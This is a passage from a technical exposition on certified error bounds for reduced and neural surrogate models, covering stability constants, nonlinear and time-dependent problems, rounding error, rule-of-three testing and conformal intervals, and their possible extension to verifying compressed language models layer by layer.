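Here $S$ is the mismatch between the network's flux and the flux that its temperature implies, $I$ is the error in the starting temperature, $\rho_c^2$ measures any reaction where there is no contact, and $R$ is the residual of the heat equation. The constant $c_F$ depends only on the domain, and $\alpha$ is the lowest conductivity, so both are available in advance. The computer divides space and time into cells and calculates a guaranteed upper limit for each term in each cell, so that the limits cover every point and not just a sample.

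For a one-dimensional melting problem, the certified error limits were 0.27 times the size of the true solution for the flux and 0.33 times for the temperature gradient. On an expanding disk, both limits stayed below one half for all three trained networks after the computer refined the cells. On an expanding ellipse, the limit for the gradient stayed above one half. In a fourth problem, with no closed-form solution, the calculation added almost nothing to the true size of the terms, but the networks' errors were larger than the solution, so there was no useful accuracy to certify. These bounds are much weaker than the plate's, but training alone gave the networks no guarantee. None of the bounds covers the position of the melting front.

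In both papers the network is the surrogate, and the error bound comes from substituting the network's answer into the differential equation. A developer who trained the same network only on measurements of a process with no known equation could not compute this bound.

### A stability constant above zero

The error bound also requires a positive lower bound on $\alpha$ at each new input. The min-θ method finds one without using the full matrix, provided that $A(\mu)$ is a sum of fixed matrices $A_q$ with weights $\theta_q(\mu)$, every weight is positive and no $v \cdot A_q v$ is ever negative. The engineer computes $\alpha$ exactly at one reference input $\mu'$. Moving to $\mu$ multiplies each term of $v \cdot A(\mu')v$ by $\theta_q(\mu)/\theta_q(\mu')$, so the sum shrinks by no more than the smallest of these ratios:

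$$\alpha(\mu) \ge \alpha(\mu')\,\min_q \frac{\theta_q(\mu)}{\theta_q(\mu')}.$$

In the two-by-two example the weights are 1 and $\mu$, and $\alpha(1) = 1.382$. At $\mu = 10$ the smallest ratio is 1, so $\alpha(10) \ge 1.382$, and the error bound there falls from 1.18 to 0.85. The method does worse at $\mu = 0.5$, where it gives 0.691 and the true constant is 1.219. Using several reference inputs and keeping the largest result helps. Hesthaven and colleagues use five conductivities for the heated plate, and their lower bound is exact at each of the five.

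The successive constraint method gets more out of the same reference calculations. For a symmetric positive definite matrix,

$$\alpha(\mu) = \min_{v}\,\sum_{q} \theta_q(\mu)\,y_q(v), \qquad y_q(v) = \frac{v \cdot A_q v}{\|v\|^2}.$$

Each vector $v$, however many entries it has, enters only through the $Q$ numbers $y_1, \dots, y_Q$. The possible combinations of these numbers form a complicated set, but it is the same set for every $\mu$. The method replaces it with a larger, simpler set defined by inequalities that every possible combination satisfies. Each $y_q$ lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $A_q$, and at every reference input $\mu_k$ the sum $\sum_q \theta_q(\mu_k)y_q$ is at least $\alpha(\mu_k)$. Minimizing over a larger set cannot give a larger minimum, so the result is a valid lower bound. Computing it requires solving a linear program with $Q$ unknowns, which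 is fast.

For the two-by-two matrix, $y_1$ lies between 1 and 3, $y_2$ lies between 0 and 1, and the reference calculation at $\mu = 1$ adds the constraint $y_1 + y_2 \ge 1.382$. The smallest value of $y_1 + 0.5\,y_2$ under these conditions is 1.191, at $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = 0.382$. This is within 3 per cent of the true value of 1.219.

Neither method can produce a positive lower bound if the stability constant is zero. For example, a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, pushed back and forth at frequency $\omega$ with a force of amplitude $f$, obeys $(k - \omega^2 m)u = f$, where $u$ is the amplitude of the motion. The stability constant is $|k - \omega^2 m|$, which is zero at the spring's natural frequency. At that frequency, changing $u$ does not change the left-hand side, so the residual contains no information about the error. The min-θ method fails at other frequencies too, because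 the weight $-\omega^2$ on the mass term is negative.

Chen, Hesthaven and colleagues (2009), in *Improved Successive Constraint Method Based A Posteriori Error Estimate*, studied this situation in an electromagnetic cavity. The two inputs are the electric and magnetic properties of the material in one half of the cavity, and the stability constant goes to zero along 12 resonance lines in the plane of inputs. Since $v \cdot Av$ can now be negative, they applied the successive constraint method to $\|Av\|^2/\|v\|^2$, whose minimum is $\alpha^2$. The original method needed exact eigenvalue calculations at 6,817 of 16,929 grid points. Chen and colleagues tightened the inequalities by reusing lower bounds from earlier rounds, which cut the number to 4,855, most of them along the resonance lines. The surrogate needed only 50 snapshots, so most of the preparation was computing the stability constant.

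They then tested the error bound with 30 patterns. These are the inputs with the largest, median and smallest lower bounds on $\alpha$ among 1,300 test inputs:

| Lower bound on $\alpha$ | True error | Error bound | Effectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.133 | 0.00000063 | 0.000043 | 68 |
| 0.0249 | 0.00000028 | 0.000083 | 300 |
| 0.00472 | 0.00000135 | 0.00397 | 2,900 |

Between the first row and the last, the true error roughly doubles and the bound grows 93-fold. Computing $\alpha$ exactly would tighten the bound by a factor of about two at most, because the tolerance Chen and colleagues chose keeps their lower bound at or above 45 per cent of the true constant on the grid. Most of the looseness comes from dividing by a tiny $\alpha$, which allows for a worst case that does not occur with this surrogate.

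### Nonlinear equations

If the conductivity of a plate rises with its temperature, the heat equation is nonlinear, and dividing the residual by a stability constant can give a false error bound. Take the equation $u + u^2 = -0.2$ and the guess $u = 0$. The residual has size 0.2 and the derivative of the left-hand side at the guess is 1, so the linear formula gives an error bound of 0.2. But the nearest solution is $-0.276$, so the error is at least 0.276. For $u + u^2 = -0.3$, the residual at the same guess has size 0.3, and the equation has no real solution.

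Reduced basis specialists deal with this through a theory due to Brezzi, Rappaz and Raviart. Rasty and Grepl (2014), in *A Certified Reduced Basis Method for Parametrized Quadratically Nonlinear Diffusion Equations*, apply it to a plate with conductivity $\mu_0 + \mu_1 u$ at temperature $u$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the size of the residual and $x$ the size of the error. Let $\beta$ be a lower bound on the stability constant of the linearized equation, which describes small changes around the surrogate's answer. The residual equals the linearized operator applied to the error, plus a term quadratic in the error. The quadratic term is at most $\rho\mu_1x^2$, where $\rho$ is a constant that the computer calculates once. Therefore

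$$\beta x \le \varepsilon + \rho\mu_1x^2.$$

Every error must satisfy this inequality, but large values of $x$ satisfy it too, because the quadratic term eventually dominates. What happens in between depends on

$$\tau = \frac{4\rho\mu_1\varepsilon}{\beta^2}.$$

If $\tau$ is greater than 1, every $x$ satisfies the inequality and it excludes nothing. If $\tau$ is less than 1, there is a gap, and the error is either below it or above it. A fixed-point argument then shows that a solution exists below the gap. Rasty and Grepl define a correction step that leaves true solutions unchanged, and prove that it moves any two candidates near the surrogate's answer closer together and keeps them nearby. Repeating the step must converge to a single solution, whose distance from the surrogate is at most

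$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{2\rho\mu_1}\left(1 - \sqrt{1-\tau}\right).$$

In the first one-variable equation, $\tau$ is 0.8 and $\Delta$ is 0.276, which is exactly the error. In the second, $\tau$ is 1.2 and, correctly, there is no bound. As the residual shrinks, $\Delta$ approaches the linear formula, $\varepsilon/\beta$.

The surrogate therefore has to be fairly good before anyone can certify it. For Rasty and Grepl's plate, the largest $\tau$ on 625 test inputs was 89 with two snapshots, 39 with four and 0.05 with eight. With eight snapshots, the largest relative error was 0.23 per cent and the largest bound was 0.29 per cent. With two snapshots, the average effectivity was 0.99, so at some inputs the calculated number was below the true error, and a user who skipped the check on $\tau$ would have mistaken it for a guaranteed bound.

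Nonlinearity also makes the bound slower to compute. With $N$ patterns, the squared residual is a sum of about $N^2$ stored terms for a linear problem, $N^4$ for a quadratic one, and $N^6$ for a cubic one. With 16 patterns, the cubic case has nearly 17 million terms. Engineers usually replace stronger nonlinearities with a simpler approximation, and the error bounds are then rigorous only if that approximation meets certain accuracy conditions.

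### Errors that grow with time

In a simulation that advances step by step, the error from each step carries into the next. The classical bound on the total error assumes that the error always grows at the fastest rate possible at any instant. This bound increases exponentially with the length of the simulation, even for systems in which disturbances eventually die out. Hesthaven and colleagues report that for unsteady fluid flow this limits useful bounds to short times and modest Reynolds numbers (slow or viscous flows).

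In *An Improved Error Bound for Reduced Basis Approximation of Linear Parabolic Problems*, Urban and Patera instead treat the solution's whole history as one unknown. This gives one equation for all times, with one residual and one stability constant that reflects how errors at different times actually interact. For the heat equation, they prove that this constant equals 1 however long the simulation runs.

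They also computed the constant for heat that spreads while a moving fluid carries it. The constant was 0.092 over a time of 0.2 and 0.0096 over a time of 2, so making the simulation ten times longer loosened the bound about tenfold for the same residual. The classical argument gives a constant of around $10^{-8}$, which would make the bound useless. They computed the two larger values on particular meshes, since the proof doesn't extend to this case.

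Some systems do amplify errors exponentially. When Urban and Patera added a reaction strong enough to make the system unstable, their constant fell from 0.13 at time 0.2 to 0.00004 at time 1. Dividing the residual by that last value magnifies it about 25,000 times. A better analysis cannot remove this growth, because two solutions that start close together move apart that fast.

### Solutions that a few snapshots can represent

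A valid bound is of little use if the surrogate is always inaccurate. How accurate it can be depends on the set of all solutions $u(\mu)$, and a quantity called the Kolmogorov $N$-width measures this:

$$d_N = \inf_{\dim W = N}\ \sup_{\mu}\ \inf_{w \in W}\ \|u(\mu) - w\|.$$

The quantity $d_N$ is the smallest worst-case error that any space $W$ of $N$ patterns can achieve. The worst-case error of $W$ is the largest error, over all solutions, of the best approximation from $W$. No surrogate that adds up $N$ fixed patterns can have a worst-case error below $d_N$. The method works well when $d_N$ falls quickly as $N$ grows, and for some problems it falls exponentially.

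By contrast, a sum of fixed patterns approximates a narrow pulse travelling down a pipe poorly, even though only one number varies and the pulse never changes shape. Suppose the input is the time of observation, and the pulse can occupy 1,000 positions that do not overlap. The 1,000 solutions are then perpendicular to one another. If each has length 1, the squared lengths of their projections onto the space spanned by any $N$ patterns add up to at most $N$, so at least one solution has an error of $\sqrt{1 - N/1000}$ or more. Even with 500 patterns, the worst-case error is at least about 71 per cent. An error bound would still be valid here, but it would be large because the errors themselves are large.

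Even when good patterns exist, the engineer has to find them. One approach, proper orthogonal decomposition, runs the full model at every training input and extracts the patterns with the smallest mean-square error. For 1,000 training inputs, that takes 1,000 full runs, most of which add nothing. Greedy selection uses the error bound to avoid those unnecessary runs, so finding five patterns takes five full runs. It starts from one snapshot. At each step, the computer evaluates the bound at every training input, runs the full model only where the bound is largest, and adds that solution to the patterns. It stops when the largest bound is below a chosen tolerance.

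Picking the worst input each time need not lead to the best possible space, but it comes close enough in favourable cases. A theorem that Hesthaven and colleagues quote states that if $d_N \le c\,e^{-aN}$ with

$$a > \log\left(1 + \sqrt{\gamma/\alpha}\right),$$

the error of the greedy surrogate also falls exponentially, though perhaps at a slower rate. Here $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ must hold for all inputs at once. For the heated plate they are 10 and 0.1, so the theorem applies if the width shrinks more than elevenfold with each added pattern. That is a demanding condition, although the plate's average error bound did shrink at least 19-fold each time as the surrogate grew from one pattern to four.

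The theorem assumes a search over the whole range of inputs, but the computer searches only a finite training set. A narrow resonance could lie between two grid points. The error bound still holds for an input there, and if the bound is large, the engineer can add a snapshot at that input. The lower bound on the stability constant is also checked only at training inputs. In Rasty and Grepl's problem, the successive constraint method needed 45 reference inputs before this lower bound was positive at all 2,500 training inputs. Wherever the lower bound is zero or negative, the user gets no error bound but can tell that it is missing.

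### Rounding error

Rounding limits how small the computed residual can get, which is probably why the plate's bound was erratic with four patterns. The fast formula for the residual's squared length squares before it subtracts, and this loses accuracy when the terms nearly cancel. With $a = 1$ and $b = 1 - 10^{-9}$, subtracting first and then squaring correctly gives $10^{-18}$, but computing $a^2 - 2ab + b^2$ with 16 digits gives zero or something near $10^{-16}$.

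In *A numerically stable a posteriori error estimator for reduced basis approximations*, Buhr, Engwer and colleagues (2014) measured the effect on a plate of four blocks with adjustable conductivities. With up to 20 patterns, the standard bound was at most about six times the true error. Beyond 25 patterns, the bound levelled off at a relative error of about $10^{-7}$ while the true error kept shrinking. With 35 patterns, the bound was between one million and two million times the true error.

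They fix this by subtracting before squaring. The residual is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, and in the offline stage the computer expresses these vectors in terms of perpendicular vectors of length 1. For a new input, it adds up the coefficients along each perpendicular direction, where the cancellation occurs, and then squares the totals. The work grows with the number of patterns at the same rate as before. With 35 patterns, the repaired bound was between 2.2 and 4.2 times the true error.

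The faulty calculation also made the surrogate worse, because greedy selection uses the bound to choose snapshots. When Buhr and colleagues selected 35 snapshots with the standard formula, the surrogate was about 10,000 times less accurate than one built with the repaired formula.

Chen, Jiang and Narayan (2017) developed another repair in *A robust error estimator and a residual-free error indicator*. It performs similarly and takes less computation when some of the fixed vectors are combinations of others. They note that accuracy matters most near resonance, where dividing by a tiny stability constant magnifies any remaining rounding error. They also propose choosing snapshots using only the weights in the surrogate's answer, with no residual. The resulting number limits the error only up to a constant factor that nobody can compute, so it is an indicator rather than a guaranteed bound.

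The evidence that Buhr and colleagues' formula resists rounding error comes from numerical tests. Damircheli's calculation for neural networks includes rounding error in the guarantee by rounding every intermediate result in the direction that makes the bound larger. This loosens the bound, which is one reason why the limit for the expanding ellipse stayed above one half.

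## What agreement on tested inputs shows

Every bound so far comes from substituting the surrogate's answer into the full model's equation. A developer who compares a compressed language model with its original usually has only a list of inputs and both models' answers to each. If the answers agree on every listed input, what this shows about other inputs depends on what else the developer knows about the two models or about how the inputs were chosen.

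### Tests at fixed points

Agreement alone implies nothing about other inputs. If $f$ is any function of one number and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the tested inputs, then the function

$$g(x) = f(x) + c\,(x - x_1)(x - x_2)\cdots(x - x_n)$$

equals $f$ at every test. At any other input, a suitable $c$ makes the gap as large as one likes. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, use the name "fooling function" for a function like the added term, which is zero at every test and large elsewhere. The test results are the same with or without it, so no analysis of those results can reveal it. Text is no different. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens, and a million matching answers leave the surrogate free to differ on all the others.

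A limit on how fast the answers can change rules out the worst of these functions. The Lipschitz constant $L_f$ is the largest factor by which $f$ can magnify a change in its input, so $|f(x) - f(y)| \le L_f\,|x - y|$ for all $x$ and $y$. Let $x_i$ be the test nearest to a new input $x$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest gap in any test. Going from $f(x)$ to $g(x)$ by way of the test gives

$$|f(x) - g(x)| \le |f(x) - f(x_i)| + |f(x_i) - g(x_i)| + |g(x_i) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon + (L_f + L_g)\,|x - x_i|.$$

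This is a true error bound that uses no equation or residual, but it is loose. In the two-by-two example, the full model's solution changes by at most 0.745 per unit of $\mu$, and the surrogate's by at most 0.707. The two agree at $\mu = 0$, so they can differ by at most 1.45 at $\mu = 1$. Their actual difference there is 0.149, and the residual bound is 0.341. At $\mu = 10$, the Lipschitz bound is 14.5, many times the length of either solution.

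The bound is loose because it allows for the two models' outputs changing in opposite directions, each at its maximum rate. In the example, they change almost together, and the gap between them changes by at most 0.236 per unit of $\mu$. But that number comes from the exact formula for the full solution, which someone who needs a surrogate doesn't have. Tests can't supply the constants either. The steepest change between two tests is only a lower limit on $L_f$, since the function may be steeper somewhere in between. The constants have to be derived from how the models work internally, and it is hard to get useful numbers this way for transformers, the networks behind language models.

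### The number of tests needed

Even with good constants, the tests must be close together, which becomes impossible when there are many input variables. Krieg and Ullrich describe the general construction, which divides the input space into equal cubes and puts a test at the centre of each. With ten input variables, each between 0 and 1, and tests 0.1 apart in each variable, there are $10^{10}$ cubes. Every input then lies within 0.05 of a test in each variable. If the two models agree at all the tests, the gap between them anywhere is at most $0.05\,(L_f + L_g)$, with distance measured by the largest difference in any variable. If one run of the full model takes a second, the tests take 317 years. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of tests by 1,024.

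Each test covers a cube with sides of 0.1 and a volume of $10^{-10}$, so fewer than $10^{10}$ tests leave some point uncovered, however they are arranged. The distance to the nearest test is a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. It is zero at every test and more than 0.05 at the uncovered point, so a method that relies only on those tests can't distinguish it from a function that is zero everywhere.

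Fewer tests are needed if some inputs hardly affect the output. *A Lipschitz Matrix for Parameter Reduction in Computational Science* (2019) replaces the single Lipschitz constant with a matrix, which can describe a function that is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. The worst-case number of tests is then the number of points needed to cover the input space after the matrix has stretched or squashed it. If only three of the ten inputs have any effect, and the tester knows which three, a thousand tests are enough.

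Smoothness helps less than one might expect. Krieg and Ullrich report a theorem about functions whose partial derivatives of every order exist and never exceed 1. With 100 inputs, any method that uses fewer than $2^{50}$ tests (about $10^{15}$) can still be wrong by 1 somewhere, which is as large as such a function can get. Structure often helps more. For example, functions that are sums of terms with only a few inputs each need far fewer tests. The reduced basis method avoids this problem by calculating an error bound at the new input.

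Even if the developer only wants the average gap over all inputs, testing at fixed points can take too many tests to be practical. For functions of $d$ input variables with a Lipschitz constant of 1, Krieg and Ullrich prove that the worst-case error in the average after $n$ tests is at least $n^{-1/d}/8$. Guaranteeing an error of 0.01 with ten variables therefore takes at least 93 billion tests. If the tests are instead chosen at random, and the function's values lie between $-1$ and 1, the root-mean-square error of the estimated average is at most $1/\sqrt{n}$, so 10,000 tests bring it down to 0.01 for any number of variables. There is still a small chance that an unlucky sample makes the estimate far off.

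### Random tests and the rule of three

Let $p$ be the disagreement rate for inputs drawn from a distribution $D$. If a developer draws $n$ tests independently from $D$, the chance that the two models agree on all of them is $(1-p)^n$. With a disagreement rate of 0.1 per cent and 3,000 tests, that chance is $0.999^{3000}$, or just under 5 per cent. With a higher rate it is smaller still. So a developer who sees 3,000 agreements in a row can put the disagreement rate below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. For a general $n$, the limit is the solution of

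$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{which is} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Drug safety specialists call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the medical literature first discussed it in 1975, and regulators require it when a particular side effect was not observed in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that observing no cases of a side effect does not show that the drug never causes it, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. The same question applies to tests of models, since a test that compares only the letters chosen in a multiple-choice exam would miss any difference in the explanations.

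The rule requires no Lipschitz constant or equation, and it works for models of any size and inputs of any kind. But it limits only the average rate of disagreement, and a limit of 0.1 per cent still allows 1,000 disagreements in a million uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would have to run the full model on three million random inputs and find that the surrogate agrees on all of them. One disagreement in 3,000 tests raises the limit from 0.10 to 0.16 per cent.

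The 95 per cent describes the test procedure, which passes a surrogate with a disagreement rate above the limit at most one time in twenty. This no longer holds if the developer tests 20 compressed copies and keeps one that passes, because each bad copy is another chance for one to pass by luck. Allowing for 20 copies replaces 3 with $\ln(20/0.05)$, which is about 6, and so doubles the limit. The test questions must also be ones that weren't used to develop the surrogate. If the developer adjusted the compression until the surrogate agreed with the large model on the same 3,000 questions, that agreement is no longer evidence about a random question.

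### When the inputs change

The distribution $D$ in the rule is the one the tests came from. Users may have another. Call the distribution of tests $P$ and the distribution of uses $Q$, and suppose that no input is more than $B$ times as probable under $Q$ as under $P$. Adding up the probabilities of all the inputs on which the models disagree gives

$$Q(f \neq g) = \sum_{x:\,f(x) \neq g(x)} Q(x) \;\le\; B \sum_{x:\,f(x) \neq g(x)} P(x) = B\,P(f \neq g) \;\le\; \frac{3B}{n}.$$

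A bounded change of distribution thus multiplies the limit by $B$. Suppose one question in a hundred in the test distribution concerns law, and a law firm uses the surrogate only for legal questions. Each legal question is now 100 times as probable, so the limit after 3,000 agreements rises from 0.1 to 10 per cent. A direct count gives the same answer, because about 30 of the 3,000 tests concerned law, and $3/30$ is 10 per cent.

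For long inputs, $B$ can be very large even when the probability of each word changes little. If a text consists of 100 independent words, each up to 1.1 times as probable as before, the whole text can be up to $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000, times as probable. The inequality still holds, but $3B/n$ exceeds 1 unless there are more than 41,000 tests.

If an input occurs under $Q$ but never under $P$, no finite $B$ exists, and the limit that depends on $B$ no longer applies. When such new inputs make up 2 per cent of uses and the rest follow the test distribution, the developer can still bound the total disagreement rate at about 2.1 per cent by assuming that the surrogate disagrees with the large model on every new input. When all the uses are new, for instance because they are in a language the tests did not include, the 3,000 agreements place no limit on the disagreement rate.

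Someone who chooses inputs deliberately can repeat the one input on which the models differ, however rare it was in the tests. A developer cannot count on finding such inputs first, because cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient black-box test (one that uses only inputs and outputs) can find every behaviour hidden in a model.

### Conformal intervals

The rule of three deals with answers that agree or disagree. When the answers are numbers, a statistical method called conformal prediction gives the surrogate's answer a margin of error. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the most common version, split conformal prediction. Applied to a surrogate $g$ of a full model $f$, it has four steps:

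1. Set aside $n$ calibration inputs that played no part in building the surrogate.
2. Run both models on them and record the gaps $|f(x_i) - g(x_i)|$.
3. For an error rate $\alpha$, sort the gaps and let $q$ be the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
4. For a new input $x$, report the interval from $g(x) - q$ to $g(x) + q$.

With 20 calibration inputs and $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, $q$ is the 19th smallest gap. The proof needs only a symmetry argument. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, its gap is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 21 gaps. The chance that it is among the 19 smallest is 19 in 21, or 90.5 per cent, and in that case the interval contains the full model's answer. In general the coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ and, if no two gaps are equal, at most $1 - \alpha + 1/(n+1)$.

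The proof uses a symmetry called exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new input is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution have this property. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, stress that the method makes no assumption about the model. A poor surrogate has large gaps and wide intervals, but the coverage is the same.

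This guarantee also holds only on average. The 90 per cent is a probability over random calibration sets and random new inputs, so the intervals may contain the right answer for nearly all easy inputs and miss it for many hard ones. The basic version also gives every input the same margin $q$, unlike the residual bound $\Delta(x)$, which grows where the surrogate is worse. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a version that varies the margin by dividing each gap by an error indicator before sorting, then multiplying the resulting $q$ by the indicator at the new input. These intervals have the same average guarantee even if the indicator has no guarantee of its own.

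Higher coverage requires more calibration inputs. For 99.9 per cent, $n$ must be at least 999, because with fewer inputs the required position lies beyond the end of the list. With exactly 999, the margin is the largest gap the developer saw.

If the new input comes from a different distribution, the ranking argument fails. Under the bounded change described above, the chance of a miss rises from $\alpha$ to at most $B\alpha$, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $B = 10$ nothing remains. Statisticians have worked out what survives under various conditions:

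- When only the distribution of inputs changes, *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) restores the coverage by weighting the calibration inputs. The weights require the ratio of the two distributions, or an accurate estimate of it from a large set of new inputs.
- For data that drift over time, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, use weighted calibration gaps, which can favour recent data. They prove that this limits the loss of coverage.
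- *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) protects against a whole class of changes at once, but the user has to specify the class, and the ratio between the distributions must be bounded.
- For arbitrary, unknown changes, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points to an online method whose coverage holds only on average over a long stream of inputs. The method adjusts its margin after seeing each true answer, so someone would have to keep running the full model.

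None of these methods gives a pointwise guarantee for an input unlike anything in the calibration set. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) warns that data very often violate exchangeability and that ordinary conformal prediction can then produce misleading intervals.

### Certified and conformal intervals on a heart electrode

Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, compared the two kinds of interval on the same predictions. The problem comes from a treatment that destroys diseased heart tissue with electric pulses. A metal electrode surrounded by blood touches heart muscle, and the quantity of interest is the impedance, the resistance to the current between the electrode and a distant ground. Dovelos trained two surrogates, both small neural networks that predict the weights of ready-made patterns, as in a reduced basis model. The first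 has one input, the ratio of the blood's conductivity to the muscle's, and was trained on 17 full solutions with ratios from 1.7 to 3.75. The second also takes the electrode's length, from 2.5 to 3.5 millimetres, and was trained on 64 solutions.

The certificate bounds the impedance using two fields predicted by the network: an electric potential with exactly the right values on the electrode and the ground, and a current that conserves charge exactly. The true potential dissipates less power than any other with the same boundary values, so the predicted potential gives a lower bound on the impedance. The true current dissipates less power than any other with the same total, so the predicted current gives an upper bound.

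Two resistors of 1 and 3 ohms illustrate this. If we connect them in series across 1 volt and guess that the voltage where they meet is half a volt, the guess gives a power of $0.25/1 + 0.25/3$, or one third of a watt, so the resistance is at least 3 ohms. The true value is 4. If we connect them in parallel and guess that a current of 1 ampere splits equally, the guess gives a power of $0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 3$, or 1 watt, so the resistance is at most 1 ohm. The true value is 0.75. Better guesses bring the limits closer together. The limits don't require a stability constant, and the checking program includes rounding error in them.

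For comparison, Dovelos computed 90 per cent conformal intervals from 20 calibration solutions for the one-input surrogate and 24 for the other, all from the training range.

| Surrogate | Tests | Certified intervals that contained the true impedance | Width of certified intervals | Conformal intervals that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input | 6 inside the range | 6 | at most 0.0021% | 5 |
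| One input | 6 outside | 6 | 0.8–15% | 0 |
| Two inputs | 12 inside | 12 | at most 0.0019% | 12 |
| Two inputs | 8 outside | 8 | 0.27–25% | 0 |

Inside the training range, the two methods performed about equally well, with intervals of comparable width. Outside it, the conformal intervals missed the true value all 14 times, because the errors were at least nine times the margin. The certified intervals still contained the true value, and their greater width showed that the surrogate had become less accurate. The conformal theorem assumes exchangeability, which did not hold outside the range, so the misses don't contradict it. Dovelos chose test points well outside the range, with conductivity ratios as low as 0.7 and as high as 10, so the result doesn't show how quickly conformal intervals fail under a milder change.

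The one-input network also predicted the impedance directly. This prediction was off by 0.02 to 0.9 per cent inside the range and by 19 to 140 per cent outside it, and it fell outside the certified interval in every test. The impedance computed from the predicted fields was far more accurate.

Certification takes time and doesn't always give a useful answer. The network makes a prediction in about a millisecond, but checking it takes about a second. A standard finite element program computes both fields in 3.8 seconds. Dovelos also used a larger network that predicted the potential separately at every grid point. The network's median error was 0.36 millivolts on a scale of 1 volt, yet the certified intervals were more than a thousand times as wide as the impedance. Some grid cells were a nanometre thick, and a tiny difference in error across such a cell implies a huge electric field. A different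 output mesh, a training objective that penalized errors in the field, and a larger network brought the widths below 1 per cent of the impedance in all 12 tests inside the range. Outside it, the widths were between 9 per cent of the impedance and 42 times the impedance.

The same study shows that a program's runs can agree with one another and still be wrong. A common engineering test runs a program on finer and finer grids to see whether its answers converge. Dovelos put five plausible bugs, one at a time, into a correct program. All five versions converged, including one whose impedance was only 0.2 per cent off, and the certificate detected every bug. A program written by a language model also passed the grid test, although it never solved the equation and its answer was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 million.

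### Option prices outside the training range

Dovelos's certified intervals were valid far from the training data but often wide. Damircheli (2026), in *Symbol-Based Residual Certification of Reduced and Neural Surrogates for Tempered-Fractional CGMY Pricing*, measured whether a certificate can also recognize the cases in which a surrogate is still accurate there. The study priced put options, which give the holder the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, here 100 dollars. In the CGMY model, named after Carr, Geman, Madan and Yor, the asset's price can jump, and the option's value obeys a linear equation in time and in the logarithm of the asset's price. The inputs are five parameters of the model and the time until the option expires.

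The full model divides the price axis into 1,024 cells and takes 240 time steps. The surrogate is a reduced model with 80 patterns that Damircheli extracted from 800 full solutions. Its error bound comes from the residual at each time step. Damircheli proves a lower bound on the stability constant that depends only on the interest rate and a fixed number. This lower bound is positive for any positive interest rate, so the error bound remains valid when the other parameters leave the training range.

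Damircheli then tried 264 sets of inputs outside that range, of which 200 were random and 64 were the corners of an enlarged range. The tolerance was one cent:

| | Certificate accepted | Certificate rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate within one cent of the full model | 193 | 17 |
| Surrogate off by more than one cent | 0 | 54 |

The certificate accepted 92 per cent of the 210 answers that were good enough and none of the 54 bad ones. It rejected the other 17 good answers because its bounds were loose, with a median of 6.3 times the true error. A cautious user who rejected everything outside the training range would also have avoided the 54 bad answers, but would have rejected all 210 good ones. Statistically, zero wrong acceptances among 54 bad answers is weak evidence, since by the rule of three the true rate could still be more than 5 per cent. The reason to trust the certificate on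 the next query is therefore the proof. However, the proof assumes exact arithmetic, and one step in computing the constants is a careful numerical search rather than a strict enclosure.

On 120 queries inside the range, the surrogate and its certificate took about 8 milliseconds per query, compared with 259 for the full model. Building the surrogate took about 25 minutes, and the time saved exceeds this after roughly 6,100 queries. Damircheli also trained neural networks to predict the weights of the patterns. All had errors at least 46 times the allowed limit, and the certificate rejected all their answers. The networks that fitted the weights most closely had some of the worst error bounds, because their predictions fluctuated from one time step to the next and the residual magnifies such fluctuations.

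The bound covers the surrogate's difference from the full model on its grid, not from the exact option price. Damircheli checked the grid's error on 32 sets of inputs inside the training range and found it was at most a quarter of a cent, but this doesn't guarantee the same accuracy for other inputs. Both studies also use full models that suit error bounds. Their equations are linear and completely known, with two space dimensions and no time in one study and one space dimension plus time in the other. Neither study certifies a surrogate of a trained network.

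## Whether a neural network has a usable residual

A trained network also has an equation that its answer must satisfy. A transformer turns each token of a text into a vector of numbers, often several thousand, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. It uses the final vectors to score every possible next token. If $x_k$ stands for all the vectors after $k$ layers, the full model is

$$x_{k+1} = F_k(x_k), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, K-1.$$

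The developer knows every $F_k$ exactly, so in principle they can substitute the surrogate's answer into these equations, just as they could substitute an approximate temperature field into the heat equation. An error bound would also need a stability constant of reasonable size, a residual that takes little work to compute, and a surrogate that produces values to substitute into the equations.

### A residual at every layer

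Suppose the surrogate has internal vectors of its own, $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_K$. They may be shorter than the full model's, so the developer chooses maps $P_k$ that lift them to the right size, and writes $y_k = P_k(z_k)$. A quantized copy has vectors of the same size as the original and needs no lifting. The residual at layer $k$ is the mismatch when the full model's own layer acts on the lifted vectors:

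$$r_k = \|F_k(y_k) - y_{k+1}\|.$$

Let $e_k = \|x_k - y_k\|$ be the error after $k$ layers, and let $L_k$ be a Lipschitz constant of $F_k$. Going from $x_{k+1}$ to $y_{k+1}$ by way of $F_k(y_k)$ gives

$$e_{k+1} \le \|F_k(x_k) - F_k(y_k)\| + \|F_k(y_k) - y_{k+1}\| \le L_k e_k + r_k.$$

Each layer magnifies the error it receives by at most $L_k$ and adds its own residual. Applying this from the first layer to the last gives

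$$e_K \le e_0\prod_{k=0}^{K-1} L_k + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} r_k \prod_{j=k+1}^{K-1} L_j.$$

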